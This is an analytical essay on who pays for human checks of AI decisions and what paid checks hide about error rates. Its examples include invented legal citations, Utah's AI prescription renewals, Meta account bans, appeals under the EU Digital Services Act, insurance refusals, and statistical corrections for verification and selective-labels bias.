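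When the person filing a brief doesn't check its citations, others have to. Suppose a brief has 24 citations and an opposing lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends ten minutes on each. The opponent's client pays $1,200 for a check that the filer could have done at home. The opponent can't safely skip it, because the judge might believe the brief. Judges and their clerks then repeat some of the work at public expense. An unchecked error in a doctor's chat mostly hurts the person who chose not to check, while one in court also costs people who had no say.

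Sanctions are meant to shift the cost back to the side that filed the errors. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri man representing himself filed a brief in which only two of 24 case citations were genuine. He said he had paid an online consultant less than 1% of what a lawyer would have charged. The court ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees. In *Lacey*, two law firms had to pay the other side about $31,000.

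Other penalties don't reimburse the opponent. The $5,000 fine in *Mata* went to the court, as did a $10,000 sanction in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). In *Noland*, a California appeals court refused to award the opposing lawyers their fees, partly because they had not noticed the invented quotations themselves. That refusal gives opponents a reason to check, but it also treats checking as partly their job. Many people who represent themselves couldn't pay a large sanction, so judges often only warn them.

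A sanction has the same weakness as a fee, because its deterrent effect depends on the filer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose a filer would need $300 worth of time to check a brief, thinks there is a 2% chance that it contains an invented case, and expects the court to catch half of such inventions. The sanction would have to exceed $30,000 before checking seemed worthwhile. If the filer thought the chance was 30%, a sanction of just over $2,000 would be enough. A warning on the court's filing form that AI systems invent cases may therefore prompt more checking than a larger sanction would, at least among people who have never heard of the problem.

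Lawyers can hardly use that excuse now, but they are still being caught. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and public embarrassment were not working and removed three lawyers from the case.

### When the alternative is no advice

So far we have compared an AI answer that a human has checked with the same answer unchecked. But many users have no access to a doctor or lawyer, so their choice is between an unchecked answer and no answer.

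Utah's case for its pilot rests largely on patients' lack of access to care. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, describes the pilot as a response to provider shortages and cost barriers. In its memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. National estimates range from 9.7% to about 25%. The Office also cites research linking missed medication to around 125,000 deaths a year in the US. A patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and can't get an appointment for a month may be safer with an unchecked renewal than with none.

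Refills handled without AI also get less checking than people might assume. The Office points out that doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little review of each case. In most states, including Utah, pharmacists can give an emergency refill of many drugs without reaching the prescriber. The Office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and at least talks to them in person, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness.

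The gap is wider in law. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant who responds to an eviction case with a chatbot's draft may do better than one who files nothing and loses by default.

The strength of the argument depends on who the users are. Suppose people end up with the right treatment 60% of the time with no advice, 80% with an unchecked AI answer and 95% with a doctor. The AI then raises the chance of the right treatment by 20 percentage points for people who would otherwise have had no advice, and lowers it by 15 for people who would otherwise have seen a doctor. It improves treatment on average only if at least 43% of its users would otherwise have had no advice. Nobody knows that share for Utah. The Office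 says it can't yet determine how safe or effective AI renewals are, partly because it doesn't know what kinds of patients choose to use them.

People who don't consult an AI model also often have other resources. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the control group was assigned no AI model but had search engines and common sense, and it did at least as well as the people with chatbots. In court, the opponent bears part of the cost of a bad filing, so a draft that is better than nothing for the tenant may still be worse than nothing overall.

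Even where it holds, the argument supports offering the AI answer but does little to settle who should pay to have it checked. In the example, a free check would raise every user from 80% to 95%, whatever they would have done otherwise. Free checks conflict with offering the answer when the provider can't afford both. If Doctronic had to give every chat user a free doctor's visit, it would probably have to close the free chat, and the people with no alternative would fall back to 60%.

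In Utah, the Office rejected a rule that would have required a medical record before any AI renewal, partly because it feared shutting out people with no regular doctor. But the draft rule would have let those people have a free video visit with a Doctronic doctor instead. It would have shut out only patients who could not supply a record and declined the visit. Some would have declined for good reasons, such as work or a poor internet connection, and others because they felt fine, even though a patient can feel fine while their kidneys are slowly failing.

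## Contesting a decision already made

A person locked out of Instagram knows at once that a decision has gone against them. They also know what they posted, so they can often judge better than a Doctronic user whether the AI made a mistake. Their difficulty is getting a person to review the decision. It stands until someone changes it, and getting it changed can take money, time or the right contacts.

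### Paying for a person at Meta

McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, disables billions of accounts a year, many for good reason. McConnell sits on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

In March 2026 Meta said AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review.

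Meta replies that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also points out that its older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. If the 13% figure is right, it is a good reason to let the AI make the first decision, but the new tools would still wrongly ban 870 people for every 1,000 that staff would have wrongly banned, and those 870 would need a way to get their accounts back.

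A second AI review could help if it drew on something the first one lacked. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) warns that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same inputs through the same automated process. In the formula for when a check is worth buying, d would then be close to zero. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons, and wants people to review the borderline cases first. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) had already announced a preliminary finding that Meta does not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, one problem was that the appeal forms did not appear to let users explain themselves or supply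 evidence.

Meta advertises round-the-clock chat or email with a support agent as part of Meta Verified, a subscription for creators and businesses. The Standard creator plan costs $14.99 a month per profile, or $11.99 through the website, and the most expensive plan costs $499.99. On higher tiers, Meta promises quicker help, then phone calls, then "active case monitoring". It cautions that agent support may not be available to every subscriber. It also does not promise that an agent can reverse a suspension, so the subscription may not include a human check in the sense used here.

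The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision includes reports from users who bought Meta Verified to get help with a ban. The case was the Board's first about a permanent ban, and the Board upheld it against an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist. More than 750 people sent in usable comments, and many described their own bans. Some said they had opened a new account just to buy Meta Verified and still got no meaningful help. Some said Meta then disabled the new account too, because its rules forbid coming back after a ban. The Board did not test these claims. People whom an agent had helped also had little reason to write in, so the comments can't show how often the subscription fails.

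The terms of sale help explain why people opened new accounts. A buyer must be logged in, and the support covers only the subscribed profile, so people who have already lost an account can't buy help for it, though they would value it most. They would have had to buy it in advance, as a kind of insurance. Suppose the chance of a wrongful ban in any year is 1 in 1,000, and an agent could reverse half of such bans. A year of the Standard plan costs about $180, so the account would have to be worth about $360,000 to its owner for the support alone to justify the price. If a banned user could buy a single month for $15, and thought the ban equally likely to be right or wrong, the same agent's help would be worth paying for to save an account worth just over $60.

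Contacts can get an error corrected when money does not. In the Board's case, the error was a false negative, because Meta had left up two posts showing a bullseye over the journalist's face. It identified them as threats only after she complained to employees she knew, and the Board noted that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. The Next Web reports that she sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, and that nothing worked until the Times intervened.

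### The European routes

In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users two ways to contest a moderation decision at little or no charge. The first is a complaint to the platform, which must handle it free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not rely on automation alone, but a person does not have to read every complaint. Users contested 165 million decisions this way in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

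The second route is an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. According to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The fees a body charges platforms may not exceed the body's own costs.

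Actual charges vary. ADR Center's *Service Fees* sets out the prices of an Italian body that is free to users:

| Outcome at ADR Center | Charge to the platform |
|---|---|
| The body rejects the complaint as inadmissible | €0 |
| Platform reverses itself or settles before a decision | €250 |
| Decision on a basic case | €500 |
| Decision on a complex case | Up to €1,500 |

Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that covers the largest social networks, opened in November 2024 with lower prices. Its *Rules of Procedure* from that period charged the platform €95 for a decision and the user €5, which was refundable if the user won. The user's fee worked like the Texas rescoring fee but was much smaller. The centre has since dropped the user's fee, and submitting a dispute is currently free, according to its *FAQs*.

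The centre's start-up grant came from a trust that Meta had created to fund the Oversight Board. Coimisiún na Meán's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) explains why the Irish media regulator accepted this. Meta had given up control of the trust's money, the grant was irrevocable and could not be renewed, and case reviewers' pay does not depend on how many disputes they handle or who wins. After the grant, the centre is supposed to be funded by platform fees.

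Charging the platform gives it a reason to reduce the number of disputes, either by making fewer mistakes or by telling users little about how to dispute a decision. In the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), the dispute bodies complain that platforms tell users too little. In one of their examples, a platform suspends an account and refers the user only to customer support. In another, users have to click a link labelled "Information for people in the EU", which opens a banner with a further link. The bodies earn money from each case, so they have an interest in being easier to find, but the law requires platforms to make this information clear and accessible.

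Few users reach a dispute body. Platforms rejected roughly 115 million internal complaints in two years, while five dispute bodies together reported only tens of thousands of eligible disputes, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. The figures cover different periods, and users may go straight to a dispute body, but there was clearly far less than one eligible dispute for every thousand rejected complaints. Many people no doubt accepted the platform's answer or didn't care enough about a deleted comment to continue.

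### A free dispute without a check

From April 2025 to March 2026, people and organisations sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 fell within its scope. According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), reviewers saw the disputed content in only 2,907 of the 10,285 cases they decided, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre made what it calls a default decision in the user's favour, and no one outside the platform examined whether the platform's original decision was wrong.

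| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's content, left up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| The user's own content, removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The user's account, suspended | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Nearly three-quarters of the reviewed cases concerned content that a platform had left up, so the 59% is a poor guide to suspensions. The rows differ because the centre's reviewers can open the user's link to a post that is still online, but have to wait for the platform to send them the post that led to a suspension. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

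Suspensions made up two-thirds of the eligible disputes from individual users, according to *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* by the centre's chief executive, Hughes (2026).

Platforms give several reasons for not sending the content. Sometimes they say they can't find it. They have also questioned whether data protection law lets them share related posts. In replies that the ODS Network reproduces, platforms argue that they acted on a user's "behaviour", not on anything the user posted, which would mean the law doesn't cover the case. The dispute bodies accept this argument for some suspensions, such as those for trying to break into other people's accounts, but reject it when the behaviour consisted of several posts that each broke a rule.

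Many suspended users don't even get a default decision. By March 2026 the Appeals Centre had received more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, and only a little over a third were eligible. It can't review a ban for alleged child abuse material, or help someone whose account was hacked. Both problems came up repeatedly in the comments to the Oversight Board.

Even when a complainant wins, the platform may not comply, because the decisions are not binding. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights, a German dispute body, recommended in almost 90% of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13%. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, report that complainants against Meta got what they wanted less than 7% of the time.

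By a rough calculation, a free dispute gives a suspended Meta user a 0.8% chance of getting the account back after a real review, even if Meta restores the account of every user who wins. Out of 1,000 eligible disputes, Meta would send the centre the content in at most about 22. If the centre overturned 35% of those, its rate for suspensions across all platforms, about eight users would win. For an account worth €5,000 to its owner, a 0.8% chance justifies about €40 of effort. The true chance could be higher, since a default decision may sometimes persuade Meta to restore an account, but the centre does not get consistent data on whether platforms follow its decisions.

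The fees do little to change this. ADR Center charges €500 for a basic decision whether or not the platform responds, so a platform that sends the content does extra work and saves nothing. It can save €250 by reversing its own decision early. At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended this way, though the share was above half for one platform and around 2% for another. In these cases, the dispute may have prompted the platform to review its decision again.

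### Refused medical care

American health insurance has a longer record of people who could contest a refusal but mostly didn't. Appealing to the insurer is free. If the insurer still refuses care on medical grounds, most patients can ask for an independent review. The insurer pays the reviewer, and patients pay at most $25 to file, which is refunded if they win. The main burden on patients is the work of understanding the refusal letter, getting records from a doctor and meeting a deadline, often while ill.

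The health research organisation KFF publishes figures for two large groups of health plans. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) covers plans that people buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment in private plans for older and disabled people.

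| | HealthCare.gov plans, 2023 | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 19% of in-network claims | 7.7% of approval requests |
| Refusals appealed | Under 1% | 11.5% |
| Appeals that changed the result | 44% | 80.7% |

The two columns measure different things. Most HealthCare.gov claims arrive after treatment, and insurers cited lack of medical necessity for only about 6% of in-network refusals. Many of the rest concerned paperwork or services the plan excludes. Someone waiting for approval has more reason to appeal, and often has a doctor who will do it for them.

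Even so, patients and doctors left about 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals unappealed in 2024, while appeals changed about 380,000. They probably appealed the stronger cases, so the 80.7% success rate cannot be applied to the rest. But if appeals would have reversed just one in ten of the others, that would be about 360,000 more.

Neither set of figures separates refusals that involved an algorithm from those that did not, and many claims about AI in this area remain allegations. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a US Senate subcommittee documented that UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating parts of its review process in those years, which suggests but doesn't prove that automation caused the rise.

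In a lawsuit filed in 2023, families of UnitedHealthcare patients allege that the company used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care, to cut off payment against doctors' advice. They also allege that the program is wrong 90% of the time, based on how often patients won their appeals. Few patients appeal, so that number doesn't measure the program's error rate. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

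Several laws now require a clinician to review a refusal of coverage without the patient having to ask. Medicare Advantage plans must have a doctor or other suitable professional review any refusal on grounds of medical necessity, and must consider the individual patient's circumstances. Since January 2025, California has had a similar requirement for insurers that use AI, and in 2026 Colorado passed the law described earlier. These rules can't ensure that the clinician reviews each case carefully. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna responded that the software involved was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster.

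### Whom effort keeps out

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a queue or a tedious form can identify people with a real need, without anyone having to judge them, if only those people will put up with it. Unlike a fee, this inconvenience doesn't automatically favour the rich, whose time may be worth more. The argument fails if the people with the most need also find forms hardest.

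Two studies of American benefit programmes tested this, with differing results. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied what happened when the government closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications from the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The effect was largest for people with little education and for those with moderately severe conditions. Longer waits at the remaining offices seem to have mattered more than the extra travel.

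To illustrate those percentages, suppose 100 people used to apply and 50 succeeded. After the closure, 90 apply and 42 succeed. If all eight lost awards would have gone to the ten people who gave up, 80% of those ten would have qualified, compared with half of applicants before. Some of the eight may instead have applied without help and failed because they had none. In either case, the added effort kept people who met the programme's standard from getting an award.

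Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, reduced the effort instead. They studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably entitled to food assistance but were not receiving it. Over nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a letter about their likely eligibility and 18% of those also offered help with the application. But the additional enrollees had higher incomes and better health than the people who enrolled unprompted. In this case the obstacles had mainly been keeping out the less needy, at least among the people who responded.

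The results are easier to reconcile if responding to an offer of help itself takes effort. A letter reaches people who open letters and act on them, much as the advice to have mammograms brought in health-conscious women. More than four in five people offered full assistance still did not enrol, and the experiment can't show what would have led them to enrol. Closing an office, by contrast, takes help away from people who already relied on it.

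Neither study involved appeals against a decision, let alone one by an AI. A suspended user or refused patient at least knows about the decision, whereas the people in Pennsylvania may not have known about their entitlement. The disability study seems the closer match for a patient who has to assemble medical evidence, since the task is difficult and illness makes it harder. People who earn a living from a suspended account are probably the best able to persist with an appeal, while a teenager who has lost only photographs and contact with friends may care as much but give up sooner.

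Organisations can contest decisions on other people's behalf, as school districts do in Texas. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases that the Appeals Centre reviewed, all about content left online. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them, but it knows of only a handful in which the platform then acted. No comparable group seems to be collecting cases about suspended accounts, and one that did would face the same problem of missing content.

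### A right that someone has to use

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits companies from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects by automated means alone, unless a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person affected has explicitly agreed. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that this prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it.

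If a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person instead has a right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The company must provide a way to do this, but it need not have anyone review a case until the person asks. Colorado's right to human review will work similarly from 2027.

That limits how many errors such a right can correct. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and 1% of people ask for a review. Even if all 100 requests were about wrong decisions and the reviewers fixed every one, 400 errors would remain.

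## What paid checks hide about the error rate

The last example assumed that 500 of the AI's 10,000 decisions were wrong. A real deployer has to estimate that number, often from only the decisions that a person re-examined because someone paid for a check or kept asking for one. Those decisions are seldom typical, so their error rate can be well above or well below the rate across all decisions.

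### Verification bias

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. To measure how accurate a quick test is, they compare its results with those of a better one, such as a biopsy. But a biopsy isn't always possible. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that if a scan for cancer that has spread shows a bright spot, doctors can take tissue from it, but if the scan shows nothing, they don't know where to look. The confirmed results are then a lopsided selection, and an accuracy figure based on them is wrong, an error known as verification bias.

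Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans and marks 1,000 as suspicious and 9,000 as clear. Doctors use a better test on 800 of the people with suspicious scans and find the disease in 200. They also test 900 of the people with clear scans and find it in 9. Of the 209 people known to be ill, the AI caught 200, or 96%. But doctors tested only a tenth of the people with clear scans, so they haven't found most of the ill people the AI missed.

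Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It groups all the cases by the AI's result, takes the share of tested people in each group who have the disease, and applies that share to the untested people in the same group:

estimated cases among the untested = U × a / (a + b)

Here a is the number of tested people with the disease, b is the number of tested people without it, and U is the number of untested people.

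| AI's result | Scans | Tested | Ill among the tested | Untested (U) | Estimated ill among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Clear | 9,000 | 900 | 9 | 8,100 | 81 |

By this estimate, the AI caught 250 ill people and missed 90, so it found 74% of them rather than 96%. The correction also raises the estimated share of healthy people it cleared from 60%, the figure among those whom doctors tested, to 92%.

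The estimate depends heavily on the few people with clear scans who turned out to be ill. If doctors had happened to find 5 of them instead of 9, the corrected figure would have been 83%. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found a similar weakness when there are few false negatives.

In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (2022), Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues extended the method to a study that screened men for prostate cancer with three tests. Of the 403 men with complete results, 221 were negative on all three. Only one of these had a biopsy, because separate software had flagged something on his MRI scan. The formula would estimate the cancer rate among the other 220 men from his result alone, so the estimate could only be 0% or 100%. The paper repeats the usual advice to give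 the better test to a random share of people with negative results.

### Why a fee defeats the correction

The correction assumes that, within each group, people who got the better test are just as likely to be ill as those who didn't. Researchers can form finer groups using age, symptoms or anything else in the records, but they can't allow for what the records leave out. In one prostate study that de Groot and colleagues describe, 54 of the 145 men who should have had a biopsy did not, and the reasons are unknown. Researchers also can't test the assumption with the data they have, because the information they would need is missing.

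When people must pay for a check, whether they get one depends on their income, how strongly they suspect an error, and how much is at stake for them. Deployers seldom record these factors. Income is the easiest to correct for. Suppose the 10,000 judgments in the earlier example are split equally between better-off and poorer people. The AI gets 3% of better-off people's cases wrong and 7% of poorer people's, and nobody in either group can tell whether their own case is wrong. Better-off people buy 1,500 checks and poorer people buy 250. About 3.6% of the checked judgments are wrong, although the true rate is 5%. If the deployer knows who belongs to which group, it can apply each group's error rate to all 5,000 of that group's cases, which gives the correct total of 500 errors. A deployer without that information would underestimate the error rate.

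The case is harder when people can partly sense that the AI is wrong. Suppose they still buy 1,750 checks, but those checks cover half of the 500 errors. As before, checkers fix 80% of the wrong answers they see and spoil 2% of the right ones.

| | Checked | Unchecked | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,750 | 8,250 | 10,000 |
| Wrong before any check | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Error rate before any check | 14.3% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
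| Errors fixed | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong corrections | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Share of judgments changed | 13.1% | 0% | 2.3% |

When buyers could not sense errors, the same number of checks fixed only 70 errors, and checkers changed 5.9% of the judgments they saw, compared with 13.1% when buyers could sense them. Checks fixed far more errors when buyers used them on judgments they suspected were wrong, but this selection also made the overturn rate a much worse guide to the error rate among people who didn't buy checks.

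Adjusting for recorded facts improves the estimate only a little. Suppose the AI gives each judgment a confidence value, and people bought checks on 750 of the 2,000 low-confidence judgments and 1,000 of the other 8,000. The checks found 150 errors (20%) in the low-confidence group and 100 (10%) in the other. Applying those rates to every judgment in each group gives 400 plus 800 errors, or 12% of all judgments. That is closer than the 14.3% found among checked judgments, but still more than twice the real rate. The buyers knew something that the confidence value doesn't reflect, such as that the answer contradicted their own doctor. A deployer could ask people how doubtful they are, but it would have to include those who don't buy checks.

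### Two ways to misread the result

The 10,000 judgments contain 500 errors. Checkers changed 13.1% of the judgments they reviewed, and applying that rate to all 10,000 would give about 1,310 errors. Readers could make the same mistake with the rescoring rates in Texas and the share of decisions that Appeals Centre Europe overturns.

The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth alleges that its nH Predict program has a 90% error rate, but that figure is the share of appeals that succeed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both numbers described the same refusals, appeals would have shown 0.18% of them to be wrong, and nobody would have re-examined the 99.8% that were not appealed. The real error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

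The opposite mistake is to treat every unchecked judgment as right. In the example, checkers changed 230 judgments out of 10,000, so the AI appears to be wrong 2.3% of the time, less than half the true rate.

TikTok has published figures of this second kind. Its *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023) put the error rate of its automated moderation at about 6%, based on the videos and ads it reinstated after appeals. Its *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* put the rate at 1.4%, defined as the share of decisions overturned. Between the two reports, TikTok expanded the count, which had covered removals, to include restrictions on who can see a video. The number of items restored after uploaders appealed equaled 57% of appeals in September and 59% in the next three months. TikTok warns against comparing these counts directly because some appeals span two periods. The counts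 also include decisions by human moderators. Still, people who appealed seem to have won about as often as before, so the fall in the error rate probably reflects the wider count more than better moderation.

The second report also gives the error rate by country, which ranges from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. TikTok's systems may work less well in Greece, or Greek users may appeal more often.

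Overturn rates can still signal a change. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes how Meta roughly doubled its actions against nudity and sexual content in late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was wrongly blocking more posts, but it doesn't show how many, because people differ in how readily they appeal. Davy compares the uncounted errors to unreported crime, which criminologists estimate by surveying possible victims. A platform can estimate its errors more easily because it holds all the posts and can have people judge a sample of them.

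### Outcomes that nobody sees

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) names a related problem in bail decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if a judge releases them, so the data used to train an algorithm on past cases include outcomes only for the people judges released. The paper calls the known outcome of a case its "label". With paid checks, a judgment gets a label only if the customer buys a check.

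*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a partial solution called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, who release most defendants and so leave few outcomes unknown. The algorithm then detains the riskiest of these defendants until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers can then compare how many of the defendants released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge fail to return. The nearest equivalent for human checks would be a place or period in which people check almost every case, as in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot.

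Judges also notice things that no database contains, such as how a defendant behaves in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors makes an algorithm's predictions and evaluation unreliable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as the harder case, in which its method can give only a range for the answer, not a single number.

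Some cases may never get a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections need every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled. Paid checks don't meet this condition when an error favours the subject, who then has no reason to ask for a check. Reweighting the paid checks can't reveal how common these errors are.

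### Learning from the customers who pay

Companies can use human corrections to improve an AI as well as to measure it. TikTok says in its reports that human moderation provides feedback to its machine-learning models. Its moderators also handle appeals, which are free, so corrections that began with an appeal may reach the models, although TikTok doesn't say that they do.

If most corrections come from paying customers, the AI will mainly learn to avoid the errors those customers notice. Suppose an AI makes 250 errors of one kind, all about better-off people, and 250 of another kind, all about poorer people. With the uptake in the first version of the example, paid checks fix 60 of the first kind and 10 of the second. The developer concentrates on the first kind, because it draws more complaints, and removes 80% of those errors.

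| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors about better-off people | 250 | 50 | −80% |
| Errors about poorer people | 250 | 250 | 0% |
| All errors | 500 | 300 | −40% |
| Errors that paid checks fix | 70 | 22 | −69% |

If people keep buying checks at the same rates, the developer sees corrections fall by more than two-thirds, but the AI's errors fall by only 40%. Poorer people now suffer five-sixths of the remaining errors.

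No published study appears to have followed an AI trained on paid corrections, so this argument remains untested. It also depends on the AI making different kinds of errors for families who pay for a check and families who don't. If the AI misjudges the same kinds of essays whoever wrote them, training it on the paid corrections also helps the families who don't pay.

Evidence from medicine suggests that an AI trained only on selected cases can be badly wrong about other cases. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read heart traces, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. Among tested patients, the models ranked someone who needed a procedure to restore blood flow above someone who didn't 74% to 77% of the time. Across tens of thousands of emergency visits in which patients didn't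 have the test, the models ranked a patient who had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days above one who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking trace usually gets the invasive test only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, worries the doctor. Tested patients with normal traces are therefore often ill, and a model that sees only the trace can learn to treat a normal one as a sign of illness. Among untested patients, a normal trace instead suggests that the patient is well.

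The outcomes differed between the two groups, but that doesn't seem to explain the poor results. Another model, trained to recognise heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, ranked the same untested patients correctly 71% of the time on the same outcome. Blocked arteries tend to leave clearer signs on the trace, so that model had a real signal to learn from.

In the researchers' simulations, weighting tested patients by everything that had influenced the choice of whom to test solved the problem, but giving more weight to those whose traces resembled untested patients' traces did not. A developer working with paid corrections would be limited to weighting by similarity, because it rarely knows why one customer bought a check and another did not.

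If the developer instead retrained on all 10,000 judgments and assumed that the unchecked ones were right, the model would be trained on some wrong answers. In the example with suspicious buyers, there would be 330 of them: the 250 unchecked errors, the 50 errors that checkers missed and the 30 wrong corrections.

### Checking a random few

A deployer can avoid most of these problems by choosing some judgments at random and having people check them whether or not anyone asks. Income, suspicion and stakes then have no influence on which cases get checked, so nobody needs to record them. Offering free checks to randomly chosen people would work less well, because those who accept may differ from those who refuse.

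The sample can be fairly small. If n is the number of checks and p the share of wrong judgments, the estimate will fall within the following margin of the truth about 95% of the time:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Random checks | Margin of error if 5% of judgments are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 percentage points |
| 400 | ±2.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 1,825 | ±1.0 point |

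The precision of an estimated error rate depends much more on the number of checks than on the number of judgments they are drawn from, so 400 checks are about as informative for a system that makes ten million judgments as for one that makes 10,000. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. Comparing two groups requires a sample from each. If the AI gets 3% of better-off people's cases wrong and 7% of poorer people's, 400 checks in each group would put the gap at about 4 percentage points, give or take 3.

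The formula assumes that checkers are always right. The checkers in the example would change 5.9% of a random sample, because they miss some errors and change some correct judgments. If the deployer knows that they correct 80% of errors and change 2% of correct judgments, it can calculate the true error rate: (5.9 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 5%. Otherwise, it needs the sample checked more carefully than ordinary requests.

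When people can sense errors, random checks are a poor way to fix them. Spreading all 1,750 checks at random would fix about 70 errors instead of 200. But a few hundred random checks alongside the paid ones would be enough for a useful estimate of the error rate.

A random sample of American insurance refusals, not limited to those involving AI, shows how much difference this makes. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined 250 refusals to approve treatment and 250 refusals to pay for treatment already given. It drew them at random from those issued in one week by 15 of the largest insurers, and counted a refusal as wrong if the request met Medicare's coverage rules.

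| | Approval before treatment | Payment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned, as a share of appealed refusals, 2014–16 | About 75% (both types together) | About 75% (both types together) |
| Overturned on appeal, as a share of all refusals, 2018 | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Wrong in the random sample, June 2019 | 13.3% | 18.1% |

The figures come from different years, and insurers handle many payment disputes outside the appeals system. But as in the invented example, the error rate in the sample was far below the success rate of appeals and well above the share of all refusals that appeals overturned. Within three months, the insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong refusals of approval.

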